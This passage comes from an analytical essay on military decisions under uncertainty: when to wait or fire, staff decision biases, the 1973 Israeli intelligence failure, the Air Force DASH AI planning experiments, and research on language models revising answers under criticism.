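Arkin's robot can take a second look because it risks little by waiting. A ship's captain facing an unidentified aircraft risks more, but he too can often watch for longer before he decides. The action threshold compares firing now with never firing, so he cannot use it to decide whether to wait.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the captain puts the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 0.75, and that the loss is still 2 for a wrongful attack and 1 for a successful hostile strike. If he fires at once, his expected loss is 0.25 × 2, or 0.5. If he waits for an identification that is certain to be right, he will spare a civil aircraft and shoot down a hostile one, unless it strikes before the identification arrives. If a hostile aircraft has probability s of striking that soon, the expected loss from waiting is 0.75 × s, which is below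 0.5 whenever s is less than two-thirds.

So the captain should wait even if a hostile pilot would have an even chance of striking first, because he counts shooting down a civil aircraft as twice as bad as being hit. If he counted the two as equally bad, he could accept only a one-in-three chance of a strike. The acceptable chance also shrinks as he becomes surer that the aircraft is hostile, and at a probability of 0.9 he should wait only if s is below 0.22. At 0.58 he would not fire anyway, so he loses nothing by looking.

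The calculation assumes that the only drawback of identification is the time it takes, and that the ship can shoot down an attacker as easily after the wait as before it. It also assumes that a strike during the wait does no more damage than one after a mistaken decision to hold fire.

Real identifications are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 90 per cent of the time for either type of aircraft, and the captain does what it indicates. If nobody strikes first, he will still spare one hostile aircraft in ten, and he will shoot down one civil aircraft in ten. His expected loss from waiting becomes:

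0.75 × [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)] + 0.25 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.125 + 0.675s

This is below 0.5 if s is less than 0.56. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability.

| How often the identification is right | Waiting is better if the chance of a first strike is below |
|---|---|
| Always | 67% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% or less | Never |

If the report were only 60 per cent accurate, an answer of "civil" would lower the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 0.75 to 0.67, which is the threshold for acting. Neither answer would give the captain a reason to change his mind, so he would risk a strike by waiting and gain nothing. Before he waits, he should therefore ask which answer would make him act differently.

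The length of the wait matters too. If a hostile aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of striking in any given minute, the captain can justify waiting ten minutes for a certain identification but not eleven. Each minute without an attack is also evidence that the aircraft is not hostile, and after ten such minutes the probability that it is hostile would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.51. But if an attacker must fly closer before he can fire, the lack of an attack at long range is very weak evidence. The danger is small at long range and rises steeply as the aircraft gets close, so the captain should make his checks early.

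Software can make such comparisons continuously. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for when to stop collecting evidence, which inspectors could use to test munitions. A program following his rule multiplies the strengths of the pieces of evidence and keeps collecting more until the product passes an upper or a lower limit. Suppose a navy will tolerate firing on 5 per cent of civil aircraft and sparing 10 per cent of hostile ones. The limits are then about 18 (0.90/0.05) and 0.11 (0.10/0.95). In the earlier example, radio silence and descent give a product of 12, so the program would make another observation. Wald's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent and that time is unlimited. A program on a warship would have to move the limits closer together as the danger grew, and somebody would have to estimate that danger.

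### How officers say they cope

Officers do not seem to work this way. *Coping with Uncertainty* (Lipshitz and Strauss, 1997) analysed 102 accounts by students at the Israeli forces' staff college, most of them male officers between captain and lieutenant colonel. The students wrote about decisions they had made under uncertainty, before the course taught them any theory about it. None of the accounts showed any sign that the officer had put a number on the uncertainty.

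The researchers defined uncertainty as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action. They found 122 cases and recorded the officer's first response to each. In 54 cases he did not understand the situation, usually because the information fitted more than one reading. In 36 he lacked reliable information, and in 32 he could not choose between options. The table lists the five strategies, with examples from the village that the enemy tanks appear to be leaving.

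| Strategy | Share of all cases | When officers used it most | What the brigade commander might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty | 25% | They did not understand the situation | Send another patrol, or ask a superior |
| Assume | 22% | Information was missing | Plan as if the bridge will carry tanks until something suggests otherwise |
| Weigh | 19% | They could not choose between options | Compare the gains and losses of pursuing and staying |
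| Forestall | 23% | About equally in all three situations | Pursue, but have artillery ready in case the tanks turn |
| Suppress | 11% | Seldom in any of them | Ignore the warning about the enemy reserve, or gamble |

The strategies officers used were sensibly but only loosely related to the problems they faced. Officers who lacked information made assumptions in a third of cases, and those who could not choose between options weighed them in just under half. In five cases where every option had only drawbacks, or as many drawbacks as advantages, the officer devised a new option.

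Forestalling deserves the most attention, because an officer who prepares for being wrong can act without first settling whether he is right. It can also make waiting safer, as when a captain readies his guns while he watches. But in 26 of the 28 cases of forestalling, the officer prepared for a particular bad outcome. In the other two, one officer improved his general readiness and one chose a course he could reverse. Preparing for a particular outcome, like using the decision-point matrix, does not help with outcomes that no one expected.

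Officers can combine strategies. Lipshitz and Strauss cite a 1987 study in which Marvin Cohen and two colleagues found that fighter pilots assumed the worst about a threat that their sensors had confirmed but could not classify. If the sensors could not confirm a threat, the pilots tended to assume the best, because evading it would expose them to other known threats. Even then, they might speed up a little in case they were wrong.

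Two people separately classified 40 of the Israeli accounts and agreed closely, a check that the fire-officer interviews lacked. The accounts themselves are less reliable, because officers wrote them from memory for an instructor. Few people like to admit that they ignored a warning, so the true rate of suppression is probably higher than 11 per cent. The paper also lists delaying action as a tactic but gives no figure for it, so it is unclear whether none of the officers simply waited or whether the researchers counted waiting under another category.

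From these results and earlier theories, Lipshitz and Strauss proposed an order in which people try the strategies. They suggested that people first try to understand the situation and gather information. If people can find no more, they make assumptions, and then they weigh options if several look good enough. They suppress their uncertainty only when all this fails. Lipshitz and Strauss rightly call this order a hypothesis, since they had analysed only the first strategy in each case. They also did not assess which strategies led to good decisions.

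### Decision inertia and choices among bad options

Gathering information is useful only while there is more to find. After more than 15 years of research on emergency commanders, the psychologist Laurence Alison and his colleagues noticed that even experienced commanders often did not act when a choice was hard. They call this decision inertia and define it as continuing to deliberate with little or no chance of learning anything new. It differs from choosing to postpone a decision. Power and Alison observe that people in this state know the crisis will grow if they do nothing, and that this knowledge makes them deliberate harder.

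*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) studied a two-day simulation of a sudden disaster. The 194 participants came from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military. The researchers tracked who communicated with whom and about what, while five experts identified the turning points. Inertia appeared when a decision had no deadline, when it involved several agencies and when nobody had set an overall goal. The agencies then talked less to each other and spent their effort collecting redundant information from their own people.

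The lack of a deadline is a surprising item on that list, because people usually blame bad decisions on time pressure. Without a deadline, people can always justify asking one more question. The finding supports the staff practice of setting decision points in advance. However, it comes from a single exercise in which the difficult decisions may have differed in other ways, and most of the agencies were civilian.

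Alison and colleagues also give a reason to prefer a poor decision to none: a team can review and change a poor decision, while a team that has not decided continues without direction. This reasoning applies to sending ambulances to the wrong hospital but not to firing a missile, so a captain who is slow to fire on an uncertain target is not necessarily suffering from inertia. To judge whether he is, one has to know whether he was still learning anything while he waited.

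Inertia is most likely when every option looks harmful. *Conflict*, a book by Alison, Neil Shortland and Joseph Moran based on interviews with veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, calls these "least-worst" decisions, according to RealClearHistory's *Inside How Soldiers Make Decisions in Combat* (2021). A soldier may have to shoot someone who might be harmless, or spare someone who might kill his comrades. *Decisional Conflict*, a chapter of the book, argues that neither the army's planning process nor Klein's recognition model satisfactorily explains such choices. In Klein's model, a commander takes the first acceptable option, which doesn't help a soldier who thinks no option is acceptable.

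In *Avoidant authority*, Shortland, McCusker and colleagues (2023) gave choices of this kind to 234 American soldiers, about three-fifths of whom had deployed to a war. Each soldier listened to eight scenarios, five of them military, and made two decisions in each. Each decision was between an option that advanced the task and one that avoided any action that might harm someone. The researchers told the soldiers to imagine themselves as a company commander in some scenarios and as the more senior battalion commander in others.

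The researchers conclude that power makes people more avoidant, but their evidence is thin. The rank they assigned had no reliable effect on which option soldiers chose. In the military scenarios, soldiers who felt more powerful were slightly more likely to choose the avoidant option, with odds about 15 per cent higher for a 20-point rise on a 100-point scale of felt power. But soldiers rated their power after they had chosen, so the choice may have influenced the rating. Soldiers found the decisions somewhat harder as battalion commanders, but this was the clearest effect of assigned rank and it only just reached statistical significance. The result fits Clausewitz's remark about bold junior officers who lose their nerve when promoted, but only weakly supports it.

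The soldiers also had to choose one of the two options, so none of them could deliberate indefinitely. The experiment therefore measured caution more than inertia.

### Uncertainty tolerance and the limits of questionnaires

If some people bear uncertainty better than others, armed forces might select them for command. Psychologists have several questionnaires that measure how people handle uncertainty. In 1994 Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published one on the need for closure, which is the desire for a definite answer instead of ambiguity. They describe a person with a strong need for closure as seizing on an early answer and then freezing on it. An officer like this would rarely suffer from inertia, but he might believe the first report he received and ignore later ones. To tolerate uncertainty well, he would have to avoid both faults.

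Rautu (2018) notes that questionnaires on need for closure, intolerance of ambiguity and intolerance of uncertainty have much in common, both in the concepts they measure and in how they measure them. A study that reports an effect of one of these traits may therefore have found an effect of another.

Some evidence suggests that tolerance of ambiguity helps. In *Measuring decision accuracy and confidence* (Wheatcroft, 2018), people acting as air-defence operators made less accurate decisions if they were less tolerant of ambiguity. Participants overall were more accurate when the stakes were higher but more confident when the stakes were lower, so confidence was a poor sign of accuracy here too.

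Other results give little support for choosing commanders by questionnaire. Shortland and colleagues gave their 234 soldiers a questionnaire that measures how much people habitually avoid decisions. Its correlation with what the soldiers chose was −0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The scenario explained about 16 per cent of the variation in whether soldiers chose to act or avoid, and differences between individual soldiers explained practically none. No questionnaire could have predicted much in that experiment, because the soldiers showed no consistent personal tendency to act or avoid. Jacobs and Gaver, in *Human Factors Influencing Decision Making*, similarly concluded from the wider literature that the context of a decision makes it hard to link personality traits to particular behaviour.

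People may still differ in ways that such tests miss. The soldiers differed more consistently in how long they took to decide and how difficult they found it. The habit of looking for the best option instead of one that is good enough may also matter. *Police Perfection* cites research in which people with this habit procrastinated more, and recent military research has linked it to least-worst decisions. The habit would be particularly unhelpful when there is no good option.

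The soldiers also made their choices on a tablet, in an assessment that took about 45 minutes. Bailey Weis, a former US Marine, told Military Times in July 2026 that differences between people appear only under accumulated fatigue, heavy loads, lack of sleep and repetition, not in a single event. If she is right, a short test may not distinguish between people who would behave very differently on the fifth night of a battle. Her view rests on experience, not measurement, but it suggests that armed forces should observe candidates repeatedly and under strain.

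### The dispute over tempo

Officers also learn what their service values, and the Pentagon currently values speed. Military Times reported that Pentagon leaders increasingly argue that the side that can sense, decide and act faster will win future wars. The department is spending billions of dollars on artificial intelligence, networks and autonomous systems to shorten commanders' decision cycles.

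Acting quickly can help a commander even if it does not improve each decision. Suppose an enemy headquarters needs two hours to receive a report, decide what to do and get orders to its units. If the brigade at the village changes direction every hour, each enemy order will respond to a move the brigade has already abandoned. Enemy officers may then stop trusting their reports or their headquarters, which is the confusion Boyd hoped to cause. An early attack can also succeed with a mediocre plan if the enemy has not yet laid mines or brought up reserves. General George Patton reportedly preferred a good plan at once to a perfect one next week. By acting, a commander may also learn things he could not have learned by watching, such as whether the enemy will stand and fight.

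Opponents of speed accept that delay can do harm but think that advocates of speed overlook the harm done by haste. A headquarters that makes ten decisions an hour and gets 5 per cent wrong makes one mistake every two hours. If it speeds up to a hundred decisions an hour and halves its error rate, it will make five mistakes in the same time. It will also make many more good decisions, so whether it is better off depends on whether anyone can catch the mistakes before they do harm. Daniels adds that an emphasis on rapid action makes bad information more damaging, because there is less time to discover that an enemy has interfered with it.

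A commander can also waste available time by deciding too quickly. If a column of vehicles will not reach friendly troops for two hours, he gains little by deciding in two minutes whether to attack it, and he gives up the chance to see who gets out. The same is true in the calculation for the captain, who should nearly always wait for a good identification when s is close to zero.

The most serious objection is that fast machine decisions could escalate a conflict. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which machine decision speeds led to faster escalation and weakened deterrence. The machines also responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. One wargame cannot show how a real crisis would go, since its players had to guess how such machines would behave. But the mechanism is plausible, because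 a government that wants to back down needs time to send a signal and its opponent needs time to notice it.

Two veterans told Military Times that speed does not remove uncertainty. John Spencer, a retired army officer, called the all-seeing eye a "myth" and considers a unit's cohesion more important than how fast it decides. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, warned that a leader's picture of the situation can become wrong within minutes. His warning is also a reason to act sooner, since a commander who spends an hour perfecting his plan may then act on an outdated picture.

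*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, describes the risks of both acting early and waiting in campaigns to influence what people believe. Opinion keeps changing while a headquarters decides, so a decision based on a single assessment may no longer fit when someone carries it out. A deliberately slow process, however, may miss the period in which action would have worked. Murray, Annett and Giordano want commanders to keep their decisions in step with events as well as make them quickly. This is sensible, but the essay gives no method for working out which risk is greater in a particular case.

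Neither side offers much quantitative evidence, and they often have different decisions in mind. Acting quickly helps most when the enemy must respond to each move and a mistake is easy to reverse, as when a brigade changes direction. It helps much less against an enemy who can sit in prepared positions and ignore the brigade's moves. A commander has the strongest reason to use all the time he has before deciding when a mistake would kill civilians or widen a war.

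People who make this argument also tend to confuse preparing a decision quickly with committing to it quickly. A staff that finishes its plan in one minute instead of twenty can attack nineteen minutes sooner, or it can spend that time checking the target and still attack when it would have anyway.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test how far software can shorten that preparation. For each sprint, developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for the crews who direct air battles. ExecutiveGov reported that crews in the first sprint worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools to provide a baseline. The Air Force has published more figures for the next two sprints.

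| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for an identified target | Draw up a course of action, with routes, timing and supporting forces |
| Time taken by machines | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time taken by people | No figure published | About 19 minutes |
| Machine answers judged workable | About as accurate as people | 97% for the best system |
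| Human answers judged workable | No figure published | 48% |

The DASH 2 figures come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Machines produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, and two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem, so the software would also have to discard nearly all of them for him. In one case, 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and the Air Force believes that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. It is encouraging that the fault is so easy to correct, but in a real battle somebody would have to find it before correcting it.

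*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the results of DASH 3, in which six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. It compares the best machine, with 97 per cent of plans judged "viable and tactically valid", to typical human performance, at 48 per cent, and gives no average for the machines. Henley also does not report how many plans each side produced, who judged them, whether the judges knew which plans came from machines, or what criteria they used. These omissions matter because professional crews failed the standard more than half the time. If the judges mainly checked fuel, timing and routes, they were testing what software does best. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, gave a more modest assessment, describing some of the machines' plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crews a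 good starting point.

Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that helped run the experiment. The figures are initial results. The simulation could not fully model weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The organisers watched for invented facts in the machines' output and reported seeing none.

Neither account of the experiments mentions a problem where the right answer was to wait. In DASH 2 the targets were already identified, so nobody had to question what they were. The tasks in DASH 3 included gathering intelligence on unusual signals, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026). This task came closest to waiting, but participants still had to produce a plan, and nothing published indicates that anyone earned credit for advising a commander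 to hold off. The experiments therefore provide evidence that software can plan quickly, but none about whether it can recognise when to delay a good plan.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind DASH, sees a use for speed other than striking sooner. He told Henley that machines can explore many courses of action, of which commanders carry out only a few, so that options stay open as the situation develops. A crew with a workable plan after one minute could keep it ready while watching the target, and drop it if the target turned out to be an airliner. Whether crews would do this depends partly on whether their commanders judge them by how fast they strike.

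## Keeping to a decision or changing it

A crew with a plan ready after one minute must still decide, as later reports come in, whether to keep to it. Clausewitz's rule for doubtful cases is to keep to the first opinion until a clear conviction forces a change. He wants a commander to obey this rule without stopping to reflect, because it is hard to reflect well in the middle of a battle. The commander sees men suffering and hears many opinions that contradict his own, and both affect his feelings. The newest report seems important partly because it is new. He made his plan hours ago, when he was calmer, so he has some reason to trust it more than what he feels now.

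Clausewitz distinguishes strength of character, which is firmness in keeping to a decision, from obstinacy. A man of character resists an objection because he has better reasons or trusts a well-tried maxim, whereas an obstinate man resists because he cannot bear to be contradicted, even when his own judgement tells him the objection is right. Clausewitz admits that this definition is of little practical help. Both men resist the same objection, and the obstinate one can usually produce a reason. It may help to ask each of them beforehand which report would change his mind, since a man who cannot think of one is probably being obstinate.

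### When a change is worth its cost

The rule makes most sense for plans, because changing a plan itself does harm. A brigade has to send new orders and turn its columns round on narrow roads, and some units will not get the message. Suppose this lowers the chance of success by 0.10. If the present plan has a 0.50 chance and a new one 0.55, switching would leave the commander with 0.45, so he should keep the present plan. If the present plan has dropped to 0.45 and the alternative stands at 0.65, switching would leave him with 0.55, so he should change. In general, he should switch only if the new plan's chance of success, minus the loss from switching, is higher than the present plan's.

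The loss from switching plans grows as a plan proceeds. It might be 0.02 before a brigade sets out and 0.30 once half of it has crossed a river, so the best time to reconsider is just before the crossing. Past effort, including fuel burnt and men killed, doesn't belong in the calculation because no choice the commander makes now can recover it, but people count it anyway. Psychologists call persisting with a losing course, or putting still more into it, "escalation of commitment".

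A commander can also misuse the rule by testing each report separately. Suppose his plan starts with a 0.65 chance of success, and the alternative is worth 0.50 after allowing for the disruption of switching. Four reports arrive, and each lowers the plan's chance by 0.05. No single report would justify a change, but together they lower the chance to 0.45. If he dismisses each one and goes back to 0.65, he will keep the plan however many such reports arrive.

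A commander can avoid this by applying the rule to his orders but not to his beliefs. He can lower an estimate without turning any lorries round. He can also become steadily less confident in a plan and still be right to continue with it, as long as he notices when changing it becomes the better choice.

The rule fails badly when the first opinion also determines how a commander reads the evidence. Suppose an analyst gives war a 5 per cent chance and then learns of three separate preparations, each three times as likely before a war as before an exercise. Together, the preparations should raise his estimate to about 59 per cent. But if he is convinced that he is watching an exercise, he may decide that each preparation is exactly what an exercise would involve, and stay at 5 per cent. His first opinion then prevents him from forming the clear conviction he is sincerely waiting for.

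### Israeli intelligence in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and took its army by surprise. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, mainly blamed the general staff's intelligence branch and its "obdurate adherence" to an assumption known as "the conception". Under this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its air force on its airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

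This opinion was reasonable when the branch formed it, because it was based on good intelligence about Egyptian thinking. But late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight for limited gains without waiting for the aircraft. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles. The branch kept the conception after the Egyptians had dropped the policy it was based on.

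The branch had plenty of warnings, but its analysts used the conception to dismiss them. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an assessment of 2 October, which began with information that a major Syrian attack on the Golan Heights was expected from the end of September. The analysts described the Syrian preparations in detail, then discounted them because they believed Syria knew it was too weak, especially in the air, to attack alone. The branch explained a deployment of unprecedented size on the Egyptian front as an exercise like earlier ones. One of its last assessments before the war listed the signs of an attack at length, but concluded that the probability was low because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed.

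The conception also discouraged them from seeking more information. The commission criticised the director of military intelligence, Major-General Eliyahu Zeira, for not using additional measures that might have revealed more. His head of research, Brigadier-General Aryeh Shalev, testified that he was willing to re-examine the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it. If so, Shalev did not doubt the conception in the sense used here, because his willingness to re-examine it did not change what he did.

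Zeira began to lose confidence only on Friday 5 October, and even then the branch rated the probability of war as "low" or "lower than low". At about 4.30 on Saturday morning he warned that the attack would come at 18.00, but it came at about 14.00.

Israel could have prepared for war without anyone giving up the conception. The commission thought that the chief of staff should have recommended mobilising some of the reserves at the start of that week, and many more by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Israel depended on its reserves, and a missed attack would do so much damage that even a small probability of war could justify calling them up. The army did not do so because Zeira had promised enough warning for an orderly mobilisation. The commission found no grounds for that promise, but the army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan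 for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone. Cost and experience were also reasons not to mobilise. In the spring of 1973 Israel had raised its readiness at considerable expense, Zeira had called war unlikely, and no attack had come.

Later writers disagree about how much the conception explains. Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* largely accepts the commission's account and blames an inability to take in signs that did not fit. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions that account and points out that nobody can plan an operation without working assumptions. This is a fair warning against hindsight, since commissions of inquiry don't examine assumptions that turn out to be true. "Groupthink" is also a questionable description of the branch, because some people in Israeli intelligence did doubt the conception. Keinon's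 *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that one intelligence officer who predicted a Syrian attack was reprimanded. By the eve of the war, five of the branch's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought that war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read its assessments did not know this, and the prime minister and cabinet received a single agreed estimate.

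### Devil's advocates, pre-mortems and red teams

One remedy is to give somebody the job of disagreeing. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* traces the Israeli army's devil's-advocate unit to a recommendation by the Agranat Commission. The unit was part of military intelligence and had to challenge that branch's assessments. Israel also gave its two other main intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, departments that could send their own estimates straight to political leaders.

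The arrangement did not prevent a second surprise, on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. By then the unit had fewer officers and a more junior commander, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) judges that it had lost its relevance. Its head still objected. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that he challenged the prevailing view four times in late September, twice in widely circulated notes and twice in meetings. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and the recovery of the Palestinian Authority threatened its position. The report relies on a letter he wrote two months after the attack, and a warning of "soon" gave a border garrison little to act on. Still, he apparently did his job, and his superiors kept their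 assessment. An official critic is easy to discount because everyone knows it is his job to object. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell (2024) blame the failure on all three problems named in the title.

American intelligence considered a similar mechanism after the 1973 war, at the urging of its director, William Colby, but never decided to create one. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the failed attempt helped inspire the Red Cell, a group set up after the attacks of September 2001 to challenge accepted views.

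Experiments suggest that an appointed critic is a weak substitute for a person who really disagrees. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than the advocate, whether or not the other members knew what the advocate really thought. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate led people to think of more support for their original view, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side.

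Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied the search for information that supports a choice already made, the fault that did the most damage in 1973. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one had preferred a different one. Half of the groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search, partly because it made groups less confident.

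Genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate can work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Groups that began with different opinions and also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing course. The procedure may have helped the member who already disagreed to keep saying so. None of these experiments used a military staff at war, and a junior officer who contradicts a general risks more than a volunteer in a discussion group.

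In a pre-mortem, the staff imagine that the plan has already failed, and each person writes down why. Everyone criticises the plan, so nobody has to stand out by doing so. The method resembles the crystal-ball exercise in the training for naval officers, but it tests a plan instead of an assessment. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for handling a flu epidemic more than other forms of criticism did. Klein invented the technique, so independent tests would be more persuasive. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the experiment could not show whether a revised plan would have worked better.

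Red teams play the enemy or attack a plan from outside the staff that wrote it. Most of the evidence about them comes from exercises and histories, which record memorable successes and failures but seldom show what would have happened without the team. In the 2002 American exercise Millennium Challenge, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, sank much of the US fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. Outsiders can also be wrong. In 1976 the American government had a panel of critics called Team B write a rival to the official estimate of Soviet strength, and several of the panel's claims about Soviet weapons proved exaggerated.

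These methods have spread much faster than the evidence for them. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that American agencies promoted such techniques strongly but made little effort to measure whether they improved analysis. An easier reform would be to report the disagreement that already exists within a headquarters. If the assessment of 5 October had stated that most of the senior analysts expected war, Israel's leaders would have had a reason to question its conclusion.

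### Filters and planners

A machine has no pride to protect, and many programs revise whenever their inputs change. They can still hold on to a first opinion. A tracking filter turns successive radar readings into an estimate of where an aircraft is. The best-known kind, the Kalman filter, combines its prediction with each new reading as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

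P is the variance the filter assigns to its own prediction, and R is the variance of the reading. Suppose a reading of height has a typical error of 100 feet. If the typical error assigned to the prediction is also 100 feet, K is 0.5, and a reading 1,000 feet below the prediction lowers the estimate by 500 feet. If the error assigned to the prediction has shrunk to 10 feet, K is about 0.01, and the same reading lowers the estimate by only 10 feet. This can happen when an aircraft flies level for a long time and then dives. Engineers guard against it by allowing for manoeuvres in the filter, which stops P from shrinking too far.

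Many tracking programs reject any reading too far from the prediction, on the assumption that it belongs to another object. That assumption is usually right, but if the track is wrong, the program will throw away the readings that could correct it.

A planning program has the opposite weakness of changing its plan too readily. If it recalculates a convoy's route after every traffic report, and two routes take almost equally long, it may send the lorries back and forth between them. Designers can prevent this by adding a penalty for changing routes, which serves the same purpose as the 0.10 in the brigade's calculation. Unlike a general's temperament, the penalty is explicit, so a headquarters can inspect and adjust it.

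Both kinds of program consider only the possibilities they have been given. A route planner will not use a ford missing from its map, and a program whose list of enemy intentions contains only retreat and lure will never predict a flank attack. Because the second program constantly revises its predictions, it can seem open to possibilities outside its list.

### Changes of mind in language models

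A language model can suggest possibilities that nobody listed, but it revises less predictably. Users have often noticed that a model defends a wrong answer and then abandons a right one as soon as someone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model has access to its previous answer only through the text of the conversation, so the researchers could erase that answer and see how the model behaved without it, which nobody can do with a person.

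The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and calculated its confidence from its internal scores. They then gave it advice from an invented second model, whose accuracy they stated as between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the first answer was either visible or hidden. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations of advice, stated accuracy and visibility.

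Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its answer, it changed 85.0 per cent of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2 per cent with it visible. When its answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed, and its confidence rose well above the justified level although it had received no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. On a very easy task, Gemma usually corrected the error when they replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, so it was not simply copying the visible answer.

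Contrary advice still had too much influence. When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. If an adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, a model choosing between two answers should switch to the adviser's answer only when it is less than 70 per cent sure of its own, but Gemma switched far more readily than that.

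| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which the model should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The top row is the most worrying. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, but Gemma often changed an answer in which it had 70 per cent confidence when such an adviser disagreed.

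GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, and GPT-4o gave too much weight to contrary advice. The researchers could not measure this overweighting in o1-preview because they had no access to its scores. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. All of these models are now old, and a quiz about latitudes is very different from a disputed radar track. Kumaran and colleagues have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and other researchers have looked more widely for the tendency to stick to earlier answers. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people and found that models may favour their own earlier choices when judging options.

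Pressure can make models change their answers even when it comes without advice. Laban and colleagues (2023) challenged models with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", which contain no information about the question. The models changed their answers nearly half the time, and their accuracy fell. An officer who checks a model this way may therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one. Asking the model how confident it is may not help much either. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's reported confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

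A machine that advises a commander should revise its estimate when it receives new evidence, but not when someone merely insists. Disagreement from someone with a good record is itself evidence. Suppose a program puts the probability that an aircraft is civil at 80 per cent, and a colonel who is right 70 per cent of the time, judging independently, says that it is hostile. The program should lower its estimate to 63 per cent and still answer that the aircraft is civil. If the colonel repeats his claim more loudly, the estimate should stay at 63 per cent. Counting the repetition as new evidence would lower it to 42 per cent and change the answer to hostile. But if the colonel returns with a new altitude reading, the program should take it into account, even if it shows that the earlier answer was wrong.

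A simple change to the prompt seems unlikely to make a model change its answer only when it has good reason to. Hiding a model's first answer from it removes its tendency to keep that answer, but in Kumaran's experiment contrary advice overturned hidden answers 85 per cent of the time. Software that links each conclusion to its sources could also count a repeated objection only once unless it comes with new information. The software would still have to recognise when a report only restates an earlier one, which human staffs often fail to do.

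## Weighing a machine's recommendation

Someone still has to decide how far to believe a program's estimates, however well it revises them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of disregarding a machine that is usually right. On the Vincennes, the computer had the correct altitude, but the crew did not use it. In the next three cases, the machine presented false information, and the person in charge disbelieved it in only one.

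### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov, who could not launch anything himself, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

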